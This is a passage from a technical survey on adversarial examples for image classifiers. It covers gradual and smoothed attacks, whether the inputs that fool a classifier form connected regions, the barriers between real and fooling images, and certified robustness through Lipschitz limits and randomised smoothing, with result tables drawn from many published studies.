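Solving every smoothed problem before reducing s takes many steps. Iwakiri and colleagues instead change x and s together at every step. Their simpler version multiplies s by 0.999 each time, which halves it about every 693 steps. With a well-chosen rate of shrinkage, the method needs on the order of d/ε² steps using function values alone. Here ε is the size of the remaining slope, so this bound is not directly comparable to the d²/ε⁴ of Hazan and colleagues. It guarantees only that the method reaches a nearly flat point, which may be a poor local minimum.

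They tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with any wrong label counting as success. The attacks saw only function values, ran for 10,000 steps, and minimised a loss plus a penalty for distorting the image:

| Attack | Success | Average steps to first success | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cloud width | 88% | 835 | 0.076 |
| Separate stages (Hazan and colleagues) | 65% | 6,789 | 0.249 |
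| Single loop, s × 0.999 each step | 93% | 4,979 | 0.246 |
| Single loop, s adjusted to the landscape | 92% | 4,436 | 0.150 |

The success rates include only images on which an attack fooled the classifier within the 10,000 steps, which puts the staged method at a disadvantage because it is slow. Iwakiri and colleagues attribute its gain over a fixed width to a local minimum at the original image. When the classifier is hard to fool on an image, small changes add distortion without bringing the image closer to a wrong label, so a search with a narrow cloud gets stuck, while one with a wide cloud can escape.

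The gain is five images out of 100, and the successful changes were on average about three times as large by the distortion measure used. The attack penalized distortion but had no perturbation budget, so some of the additional successes may be images that the classifier mislabels only after a larger change. A test with a strict budget would not count those.

Jang and colleagues ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where a fixed cloud and the simpler single-loop method both succeeded every time. The largest change to any number averaged 0.25 with the fixed cloud and 0.31 with the shrinking one. The version that adjusts s to the landscape averaged 0.22, with 99% success, and Jang and colleagues' best method averaged 0.20. On a scale from 0 to 1, even 0.20 would be more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. Fooling regions are evidently easy to reach that far away, with or without a shrinking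 cloud, so we can't tell from this experiment whether smoothing would find the smaller ones that may lie within 8/255.

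## Are the inputs that fool a classifier joined by continuous paths?

Whether smoothing helps an attacker depends on how broad a classifier's fooling regions are. Their shape matters even more to an attacker who changes the image while keeping its label fixed. Such an attacker can turn a photograph of a dog into one of skiers in small steps, keeping the label "dog" throughout, only if the "dog" region extends from one image to the other.

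A continuous path between two images gradually changes one into the other, without jumps. A decision region is connected if any two images in it can be joined by a path that never leaves it. Nobody can check every point on a path, so the experiments below test many points and assume that the label doesn't change between them.

### One region or many pieces

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, asked whether a network gives each label one connected region or many separate ones. They took two images with the same label and tried the straight line between them, which consists of blends of the two. If some blends had a different label, they took the midpoint and, where necessary, made the smallest change that restored the label. They then repeated the procedure between each image and this new point until the whole path kept the label.

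They did this on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. One image in each pair was an unaltered photograph, and the other was one of the following:

- another photograph with the same label
- a photograph of something else, altered to receive that label
- random noise, altered to receive that label

They tested 1,000 pairs of each kind and found a path every time, usually close to a straight line. Each fooling image was therefore in the same connected region as the real photograph it was paired with.

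However, the regions were not convex, meaning they did not contain every blend of the images in them. On ImageNet networks, a random blend of two photographs with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually lost it.

For some networks, connected regions are a mathematical certainty. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, prove that every decision region is connected if three conditions hold:

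1. No layer has more units than the layer before it, counting the input as the first layer.
2. Each unit's response is continuous, always rises with its input, and can take any value.
3. The weight matrices between layers have full rank, which is almost always true in practice.

The limit on width is exact, because one extra unit can be enough to split a region. Suppose a network takes a single number x as input and uses leaky ReLU units, which return a positive input unchanged and multiply a negative one by a constant α between 0 and 1. With one unit, the response rises steadily with x, so each label occupies a single interval. With two units, the network can add the responses to x and −x, which gives (1 − α)|x|. If it labels x "dog" whenever |x| exceeds 1, the "dog" region has one piece below −1 and another above 1, and no path within the region joins them.

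Most image classifiers don't meet these conditions. A layer with 64 filters that each produce one number per pixel turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536. The common ReLU unit also returns zero for every negative input, so its output doesn't always rise with its input. For these classifiers, only experiments can show whether the regions are connected.

A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. Two paths around opposite sides of a ring can join the same points, but we cannot gradually shift one into the other without crossing the hole. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes by joining four images with the same label into a closed loop and trying to fill it with a surface of images that all keep the label. They filled all 6,000 loops they tried, 1,000 on each of six ImageNet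 networks. As a control, they ran the same procedure on an artificial region with a known hole. The procedure correctly failed to fill loops around the hole when the hole was at least as large as the method's resolution, about half a step per pixel on a 255-step scale.

The corners of these loops were photographs, not fooling images, and the surfaces could include colour values outside the valid range. The result therefore shows that the regions have a simple overall shape, but not that an attacker could submit every image on those surfaces.

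### Moving at right angles to the gradient

An attacker who wants a photograph of a terrier labelled "goose" can start from a photograph of a goose and move towards the terrier. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, do this with a method called level set traversal. A level set is the set of all images to which the classifier gives the same confidence for a label, here "goose". The gradient points in the direction in which confidence changes fastest, and a small move at right angles to it leaves confidence almost unchanged. Each round of the method has five steps:

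1. Find the difference between the current image and the terrier photograph.
2. Compute the gradient and remove the part of the difference that lies along it.
3. Move a small distance along what remains.
4. Make a slight change that raises the confidence in "goose", to correct for any curvature.
5. Stop if the confidence has fallen too far below its starting value, and otherwise repeat.

The third and fourth steps resemble the predictor and corrector of a continuation method. Each step rules out only one direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so 150,527 directions remain, which helps explain how the search can get so close to the terrier.

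Balasubramanian and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five target photographs from other classes. After each run, they checked the straight line from the starting photograph to the final image. The table gives the average confidence in the starting label, from 0 to 1, and the average ℓ∞ distance between the final image and the target photograph. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and DeiT-S is a small vision transformer.

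| Network | Confidence at the start | Confidence along the line | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.746 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.116 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.821 |

The confidence stays high along the straight lines, even on the adversarially trained networks. But the developers of those two networks trained them against changes of up to 4/255, or 0.016, and the final images are about 50 times that far from their targets. A few extreme colour values don't account for all of this distance, because the root-mean-square difference on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 0.029, still nearly twice the training limit. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not design the method to stay within that limit, so fooling images closer to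 the targets may still exist.

Another test covered the triangle between a starting photograph and two of its final images, using 66 evenly spaced blends of the three. Average confidence was 0.56 on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 on the adversarially trained one. For DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59. Adversarial training can therefore widen the high-confidence region far from the photographs, but doesn't always.

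### Barriers between real and fooling images

The same team got a very different result with fooling images made by a direct search, which starts from the terrier. On an ordinary ResNet-50, they followed the straight line from such an image to a real photograph of the target class, for 1,000 pairs. The median confidence was high at both ends but dropped to almost zero in between. This is a barrier, a stretch of low scores between two images with high scores.

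Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, measured such barriers on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. They used the loss for the shared label, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 10%, and a loss of 5.8 to 0.3%. They blended the images of each pair in 250 steps and recorded the highest loss, for 5,000 pairs of real photographs and 5,000 pairs of a real photograph and a fooling image:

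| | Two real photographs | Real photograph and fooling image |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss, mean | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Highest loss, median | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Rise above the worse end, mean | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Rise above the worse end, median | 0.47 | 5.30 |

The rise is a better measure of a barrier because the classifier is unsure about some real photographs. More than half of the average of 2.27 is already present at one end of the line. Measured by the rise, the average barrier is five times as high when one image is a fooling image.

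Two images can be in the same region even if there is a barrier on the straight line between them. To get around the barrier, Vrabel and colleagues take the blend with the highest loss and lower its loss by gradient descent. It can move only at right angles to the original line, so it can't slide towards either end. The path then runs in two straight segments through the new point, and if either segment has a barrier, they repeat the procedure there.

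In their examples, one round was enough to connect two real photographs. Connecting a photograph of a revolver, altered so that the classifier labelled it "golf ball", to a photograph of a golf ball took more rounds. They found a path in every example they tried, but they don't say how many they tried. The 10,000 measurements in the table cover only the barriers on straight lines, so there is no comparable success rate for finding paths around them.

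Vrabel and colleagues also used barriers to detect fooling images, by looking for them along the line from each test image to a reference image with the same label. On CIFAR-10 the detector was right 93.7% of the time against one advanced attack, but only 69.8% against a simple one-step attack. Both were standard attacks, not designed to evade the detector. Level set traversal produces fooling images with no barrier on the line to their starting photograph, so an attacker who knew the reference image might avoid detection by starting from it.

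### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues suggest that regions are connected because the input space has so many dimensions. Their argument comes from percolation theory, the study of how randomly filled cells join up. If we fill each square of a large flat grid with probability p, the filled squares form separate clusters when p is below about 0.59. Above this threshold, a single cluster extends across the grid.

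The threshold falls as the number of dimensions grows, because each cell has more neighbours. In d dimensions, a cell shares a face with 2d others, so a chain of filled cells can keep growing once p is slightly above 1/(2d). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.016%.

To apply this to an untrained network, Vrabel and colleagues divide the input space into cubes so small that the output barely changes within each one. They group similar outputs and treat each cube's group as random and independent of its neighbours'. With ten equally likely groups, p is 0.1 and a cube has on average 614 neighbours in its own group. By their formula, the chance that the cube is cut off from the main cluster is about e^(−pd), or 10⁻¹³³.

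They acknowledge that the assumption of independence is false, because a network gives neighbouring images similar outputs. They expect this similarity to make connections more likely, so they offer the result as a conjecture. But similarity between neighbours doesn't guarantee a connection. Suppose the two-unit network from earlier uses only the first of 3,072 input numbers. Nearly all neighbouring cubes then have the same label, but the "dog" region is still in two pieces.

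Evidence from untrained networks is limited. Vrabel and colleagues show a path of four straight segments between two artificial images on an untrained network. Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops they tried on networks trained on CIFAR-100, but only 877 of 1,520 on untrained ones. The other 643 attempts reached the refinement limit, but that doesn't prove there were holes. The comparison is also imperfect because an untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so Swaminathan and Akgün had to subtract the average from each score to get a variety of labels. Still, the difference suggests that training makes the regions simpler, and that high dimension alone doesn't explain the nearly straight paths in trained networks.

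Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that an enormous number of regions surround every image. He found that adding a single perturbation to many images could give each a different chosen label. On an ImageNet network, this worked for every image in batches of up to about 160. If a perturbation moves each image into a random high-confidence region, each image has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting its chosen label. Getting all the chosen labels for 100 images would then require about 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, regions around each image.

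This estimate treats every region as separate and every label as independent. A single connected region could have many arms that pass close to the image, and the calculation would count each arm as a separate region. The estimate is therefore compatible with the paths that Fawzi and colleagues found. The perturbations were also well above the usual limit of 8/255, so the estimate doesn't describe the space within that limit.

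### Curved paths within the budget

None of the paths described so far had to stay within a perturbation budget. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, imposed this requirement. They ran projected gradient descent twice on the same photograph from different random starts, which gave two perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂, that both fooled the classifier. They then joined these with a curve:

B(s) = (1 − s)² δ₁ + 2s(1 − s) δ_c + s² δ₂

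As s goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from δ₁ to δ₂, bending toward the control point δ_c. Kim and colleagues adjusted δ_c to raise the loss for the correct label along the whole curve, kept every point within the perturbation budget, and tested 50 points between the ends. In a harder version, δ₁ came from an attack on one photograph and δ₂ from an attack on another, and every perturbation on the path had to fool the classifier on both.

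The table gives the share of points that succeeded on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255:

| What each perturbation has to fool | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 100% | 100% |
| Two photographs of the same class | 35.0% | 98.9% |
| Two photographs of different classes | 33.5% | 99.0% |

The curve helps only when one perturbation has to fool two photographs. In those cases, the ends of the line are not solutions, because each attack targeted only one of the photographs. A straight line can therefore fail near its ends even if no barrier separates the perturbations that fool both. The curve succeeds because adjusting δ_c amounts to a new search for a perturbation that fools both.

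The trimming also makes 50 successes less impressive than they look. The control point doesn't have to stay within the budget, and under the published settings each of its values can move by about 0.3, nearly 20 times the budget. After trimming, the perturbations along much of the curve may be almost identical.

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₁ budget, only 62.3% of points on the curves fooled the classifier on both photographs in same-class cases, and 77.9% did in different-class cases. The results varied widely between cases. Each figure comes from 25 cases, all using photographs of cats and dogs. Even if all 25 succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

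Kim and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, so a path could pass from "dog" to "fox" and still count as unbroken. Such a path would not work for an attacker who needs "dog" throughout. They also measured these paths only on networks with ordinary training, where the boundary is so close to the photographs that a path has plenty of room within the budget.

### How close the boundary is and how it bends

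Paiton and colleagues measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, they looked for the smallest change that fooled the network, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and continued until they had 50 directions. The table shows the number of photographs for which a change in the first or tenth direction fooled the network within a given ℓ₂ distance. I converted these counts from their accuracy figures.

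| ℓ₂ distance | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

This helps explain why straight lines between perturbations of a single photograph worked so well for Kim and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm allows an ℓ₂ distance of up to 1.74. An ordinary network's decision boundary is often about 0.1 from the photograph, so two strong perturbations and the line between them can lie far beyond it. On an adversarially trained network, the boundary is much closer to the edge of the budget, and a straight line might fail.

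Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of the 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they combined more directions, which suggests that fooling regions are broad rather than isolated points. That is encouraging for an attacker who uses smoothing. However, the measurements exclude directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid range of colour values, which made up as much as 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one.

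Different directions can also lead to different wrong labels. Adversarial training increased the variety of labels near a photograph for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes on the main network tested, and for six on a larger one. A targeted attacker can use only the directions that lead to the chosen label.

The way the boundary bends also affects paths. Fawzi and colleagues measured its curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs on two small networks. It was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and many of the curved directions were the same from one photograph to another. They collected 200 of these shared directions and measured how much of a change lay within them, as a fraction of its length:

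| Type of change | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools the network | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Blending two photographs therefore moves the image mostly in directions that hardly affect the label. This fits the finding that images on the straight line between two photographs with the same label usually have that label too.

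Both teams found that where the boundary of an ordinary network curves, it tends to bulge away from the photograph. Suppose the region with the correct label is a disc of radius 1 around the photograph, and two fooling images lie 1.1 from its centre, in directions at right angles to each other. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.78 from the centre, inside the disc, so the line crosses a barrier. A curve that stays 1.1 from the centre avoids it.

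If the boundary were flat, the straight line between two images just beyond it would stay on the fooling side. Adversarial training flattened the boundary on CIFAR-10, so it may make the remaining fooling images easier to join, even though it leaves fewer within the budget. None of these studies tested this directly. Paiton and colleagues found that, in the directions that led to nearby boundaries, more curvature remained after adversarial training on MNIST (handwritten digits) than on CIFAR-10.

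### From a connected region to a successful attack

None of these experiments found a trained classifier's region split into separate pieces, whereas theory predicts isolated clusters of solutions in some random mathematical problems. But the experiments could test only fooling images that an attack had already found, so they would have missed any small isolated piece that no attack reaches.

Even a connected region may not contain a path that a gradual attack can follow. For example, a "dog" region could be shaped like a U, with both arms pointing towards a photograph of a cat. The arms join at a distance of 10 from the cat. One arm ends at a distance of 3 and the other at 1, and the attack must end within a distance of 2. An attacker who starts at the bend and steadily reduces the allowed distance may enter the shorter arm and get stuck at 3, where the solution path has a fold. The path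 to the other arm goes back out to a distance of 10, which is farther than the attacker is now allowed to go.

The attacker needs a path on which the distance to the original image keeps falling until it is within the budget. Level set traversal is the closest test for such a path, because it moves towards the target photograph at every step. On the adversarially trained networks, it stopped while the distance was still far above the budget, though a method designed to reduce the largest change might get closer.

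The attacker also has to find the path. Level set traversal and the methods for getting around barriers and adjusting curves all use exact gradients, which an attacker who sees only scores has to estimate. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an estimate from 50 random changes is almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.02. Removing the part of a step that lies along the estimated gradient therefore does almost nothing to keep the label from changing.

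These results all come from images, whose colour values can be changed by tiny amounts. Vrabel and colleagues note that they did not test other kinds of data and that their method needs a continuous input. Text has no halfway point between two words, so a path through it would have to be a series of jumps. These experiments don't show whether the label would stay the same after each jump.

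## Can a classifier guarantee that there is nothing to find?

Every search described so far, direct or gradual, can succeed only if a fooling image exists within the perturbation budget. A certificate proves that no such image exists within a stated distance of an input. A gradual attack can start far outside that distance and take any route, but it has to end inside it, where every image has the original label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that such a proof doesn't depend on whether any given attack succeeds.

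A certificate shows that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classifier can confidently mislabel an image and still have a certificate there, which means it also mislabels every image nearby. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a chosen distance. *LiST* (2026) points out that a classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

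### A limit on how fast the scores can change

Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by m = 2, and this gap changes by at most L = 4 per unit of distance. After the attacker moves the image a distance d, the gap is at least 2 − 4d. This is positive whenever d is below 0.5, so "cat" still has the higher score within that distance. In general, the gap stays positive at any distance below m/L. With more than two labels, we repeat the calculation for each of the other labels and keep the shortest distance.

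L is called a Lipschitz constant. The earlier estimate of how far an attacker can lower the margin used the slopes at the image itself, so it held only over short distances. L limits the slope everywhere, so using it instead gives a proven bound.

Brau and colleagues start from a Lipschitz constant L for the network's whole list of scores. One score can rise while another falls, so in the ℓ₂ norm the gap between them can change up to √2 times as fast as the list does. The certified distance is therefore m/(√2 L), where m is the gap between the top two scores.

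It is hard to find a value of L that is both valid and small. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, because each layer stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its own constant, but the product is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. After ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the certified distance is about a millionth of what it could be.

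Developers therefore build networks from layers that cannot stretch distances at all. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so its constant is exactly 1, and multiplying many such constants still gives 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get such matrices:

- penalise any departure from orthogonality during training, which enforces the limit only approximately
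- compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix
- restrict each training update so that the matrix stays orthogonal

The developer also has to train for large margins, because a network with L = 1 and tiny margins gives valid but useless certificates. After training, computing a certificate takes one run of the network.

### A vote among noisy copies

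Randomised smoothing provides certificates for any classifier, even one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its name and its tightest guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The program makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise of width s to every pixel value, and returns the label that the classifier gives to most of the copies. Attackers use the same Gaussian averaging to find a path, but here the defender deploys the averaged classifier.

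If a noisy copy gets the top label with probability p, no change smaller than

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ₂ norm can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

When the attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know that 1% of the original cloud gets other labels, but not where those points are. The worst place for them is where the move increases the cloud's density the most, which is as far as possible in the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, 2.33 standard deviations (a distance of 1.16) ahead of the image. A move of 1 leaves the boundary 0.33 standard deviations ahead, and 63% of the copies still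 get the original label. The vote ties only when the move reaches 1.16. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the bound holds for all of them. Since the real classifier could be the worst one, nobody can certify a larger distance from p alone.

Cohen and colleagues point out that the same guarantee follows from a Lipschitz bound. The quantity Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance, which is 2 when s = 0.5. It starts at 2.33, so it cannot reach zero, where the vote is tied, within a distance of 1.16.

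A program cannot compute p exactly for a neural network, so it counts labels in a sample and uses a cautious lower estimate of p. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%. The sample size also limits the certified distance R. If all 10,000 copies in a sample get the same label, the lower estimate of p is 0.9993, which gives R = 1.60 when s = 0.5. If all 100,000 copies in a larger sample do, R rises only to 1.91.

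### How much current classifiers can certify

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leading models on RobustBench with their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the best smoothing results for ℓ₂ certificates. The ℓ∞ certificate comes from a comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Clean accuracy is the accuracy of the same model on unaltered images.

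| Images and limit | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 35.3% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | – | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ₂, 1 | – | – | 64% | 79% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap is 40 percentage points in the ℓ∞ norm and about 24 in the ℓ₂ norm. ImageNet has no matching pair. A change of 4/255 to every number in a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ₂ length of about 6.1, but the largest distance in the smoothing results is 3, where certified accuracy is 29%.

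In the ℓ∞ case, overly cautious proofs do not explain the gap. The network with 35.3% certified accuracy has only 35.7% accuracy under attack, so the proof understates its robustness by at most 0.4 points. Its developers used SABR, a training method based on interval bounds. These bounds, computed layer by layer, give the range of values each unit can take when every colour value varies within the budget. Training a network to keep these ranges narrow makes it easy to certify but much less accurate. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of such training methods, reports almost the same certified accuracy, 35.28%. With a budget of 2/255, its best certified accuracy is 64.41%, from a model with 78.82% clean accuracy.

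With smoothing, the proof accounts for some of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) narrowed this gap by also using an estimate of the original classifier's Lipschitz constant. Because the constant was only an estimate, the resulting certified accuracy is not guaranteed.

Smoothing has improved a lot on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images at a distance of 1, which is enough to change ten pixels by 80 steps out of 255 or 1,000 pixels by 8. Much of the progress since then comes from placing a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues then trained the classifier on noise chosen to make the diffusion model's mistakes as harmful as possible, and certified 64%. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so that figure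 could easily be off by nine points. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.5, a 2019 method in their comparison did slightly better than theirs, with 63.4%.

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit do best at short distances. On CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 81.7% of images within a distance of 0.14, 68.6% within 0.28 and 55.8% within 0.42. On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 41.0% clean accuracy and certified only 22.4% of images at a distance of 1.

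A certificate in one norm can also be weak in another. The network BRONet-L certifies 42.5% of CIFAR-10 images within an ℓ₂ distance of 0.42, but under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 it classifies only 21.0% correctly. Measured in the ℓ₂ norm, those attacks can move an image about four times the certified distance.

### What a certificate costs

The best undefended models in Bunzel's comparison label 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% of ImageNet images correctly. For the models that perform best under ℓ∞ attack, this accuracy is 5.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 points lower on ImageNet. For the certified CIFAR-10 models in the table, it is 47 points lower in the ℓ∞ norm and 24 points lower in the ℓ₂ norm. Some of this gap exists because the certified models are much smaller than the best undefended ones.

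Developers can trade some certified accuracy for clean accuracy. The hybrid network in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) has a clean accuracy of 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and certifies 44.3% of images at a distance of 0.75. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 54.6% at that distance, but their clean accuracy is 75.2%.

Smoothing also takes far more computation when the classifier is in use. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy copies of each image through the diffusion model and the classifier. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original 2019 procedure, with up to 100,000 copies per image, takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images, or nearly two minutes each. LipNeXt needs one run per image, but its training is computationally heavy. For its largest version, each pass through the ImageNet training set took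 the equivalent of 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors.

### A distance is not a meaning

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits that had a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They exploited this guarantee by looking for changes that would alter what people saw rather than the classifier's label.

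Their program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. Tramèr and colleagues also altered digits by hand, then asked people to label 100 images of each kind. People saw a different digit in 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were still valid, so if an altered "3" looked like a "5", a classifier guaranteed to call it "3" had to get it wrong.

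A limit of 0.4 is very large, since 0.5 would let an attacker turn any image uniformly grey. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is about 0.03, which leaves much less room to change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. The ℓ₂ change was 19, more than six times the largest distance that Hedayatnia and colleagues certify. The distances currently certified for photographs are probably too small to cause this problem often, but Tramèr and colleagues expect it to appear as the distances grow.

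Finding a better distance than ℓ₂ is hard. Random noise with the same ℓ₂ length of 19 leaves the goldfinch recognisable, so a limit that excludes the pineapple also excludes harmless noise. We would need a measure under which every image of a goldfinch is closer to a given goldfinch than any image of something else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because we could then label any image by finding its nearest labelled example. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and makes a related point in its title.

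### Certificates for text

The Lipschitz route is difficult for text classifiers because most of them use attention layers, the building blocks of transformers. An attention layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so there is no limit to how fast its output can change. Researchers have designed substitutes that do have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at distances comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

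Smoothing works for any classifier, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that it doesn't require continuous data or Gaussian noise. For text, the noise can be hiding random words. Suppose a spam filter labels many copies of a 100-word message, each with only ten words visible, and 80% of the copies are labeled "spam". If an attacker replaces three words, 73% of all possible copies show none of the replacements and keep their labels. The share labeled "spam" can therefore fall by at most 27 points, to 53%, which is still a majority, so the message keeps its label. With four replacements the share could fall to 45%, so the guarantee covers at most three.

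Existing certificates for text cover edits such as a limited number of replaced words or swaps from a fixed list of synonyms. The mismatch between distance and meaning is worse for text than for images. Adding "not" is a single edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly every word and fall outside any certificate.

### Does a smoother landscape help an attacker farther out?

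A certificate covers only images within its distance, and the smoothness it relies on might make images beyond that distance easier to reach. Keller's formula for the guaranteed step of a continuation method gives a longer step when H_x changes more slowly with x. Adding wider noise lowers the maximum rate at which H_x can change, so an attacker should be able to take longer steps on a smoothed classifier.

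This inference from the formula could be wrong. The formula also contains the size of the inverse of H_x, which grows as the landscape flattens, and that shortens the guaranteed step. A Lipschitz limit on its own doesn't prevent sudden changes of slope either. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope jumps from -1 to 1 at zero. Even if the steps get longer, a direct search would benefit too, so a gradual attack might gain no advantage.

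The inference is clearest for an ideal two-label classifier whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary, which Brau and colleagues call a signed distance classifier. Its certificates are as large as possible because they certify the exact distance to the nearest fooling input. But an attacker can read that distance from the score and get the direction from the gradient, so wherever the gradient exists, a single step reaches the boundary.

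Experiments on real networks give only indirect evidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues observe that level set traversal works well with fairly large steps where the landscape curves little. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple networks with the same clean accuracy (about 45%) on CIFAR-10. As the attack grew stronger, confidence fell more smoothly in the network with the tighter Lipschitz limit, but fooling that network took larger changes.

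Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test in *Et Tu Certifications*, where they used certificates to guide an attack on smoothed classifiers. While the label is still correct, the attack computes the certified distance and steps slightly farther, because the certificate rules out adversarial examples any closer. Once the label changes, the attack computes the certified distance for the wrong label, moves almost that far back towards the original input, and repeats. This second stage is a gradual attack in which each step is guaranteed to keep the wrong label.

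On CIFAR-10 with s = 0.5, the new attack's median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, and it took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, its median change was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for projected gradient descent, but it succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82%. The medians cover only successful attacks, so part of the new attack's advantage on ImageNet may come from failing on the harder images.

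Cullen and colleagues also doubled the width of the noise, expecting in theory that smoother gradients would make the classifier easier to attack. The table shows how far beyond the certified distance the typical successful attack ended:

| Images | Attack | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Guided by certificates | 82% | 90% |
| MNIST | Projected gradient descent | 96% | 123% |
| CIFAR-10 | Guided by certificates | 56% | 56% |
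| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 72% | 77% |
| ImageNet | Guided by certificates | 127% | 157% |
| ImageNet | Projected gradient descent | 211% | 188% |

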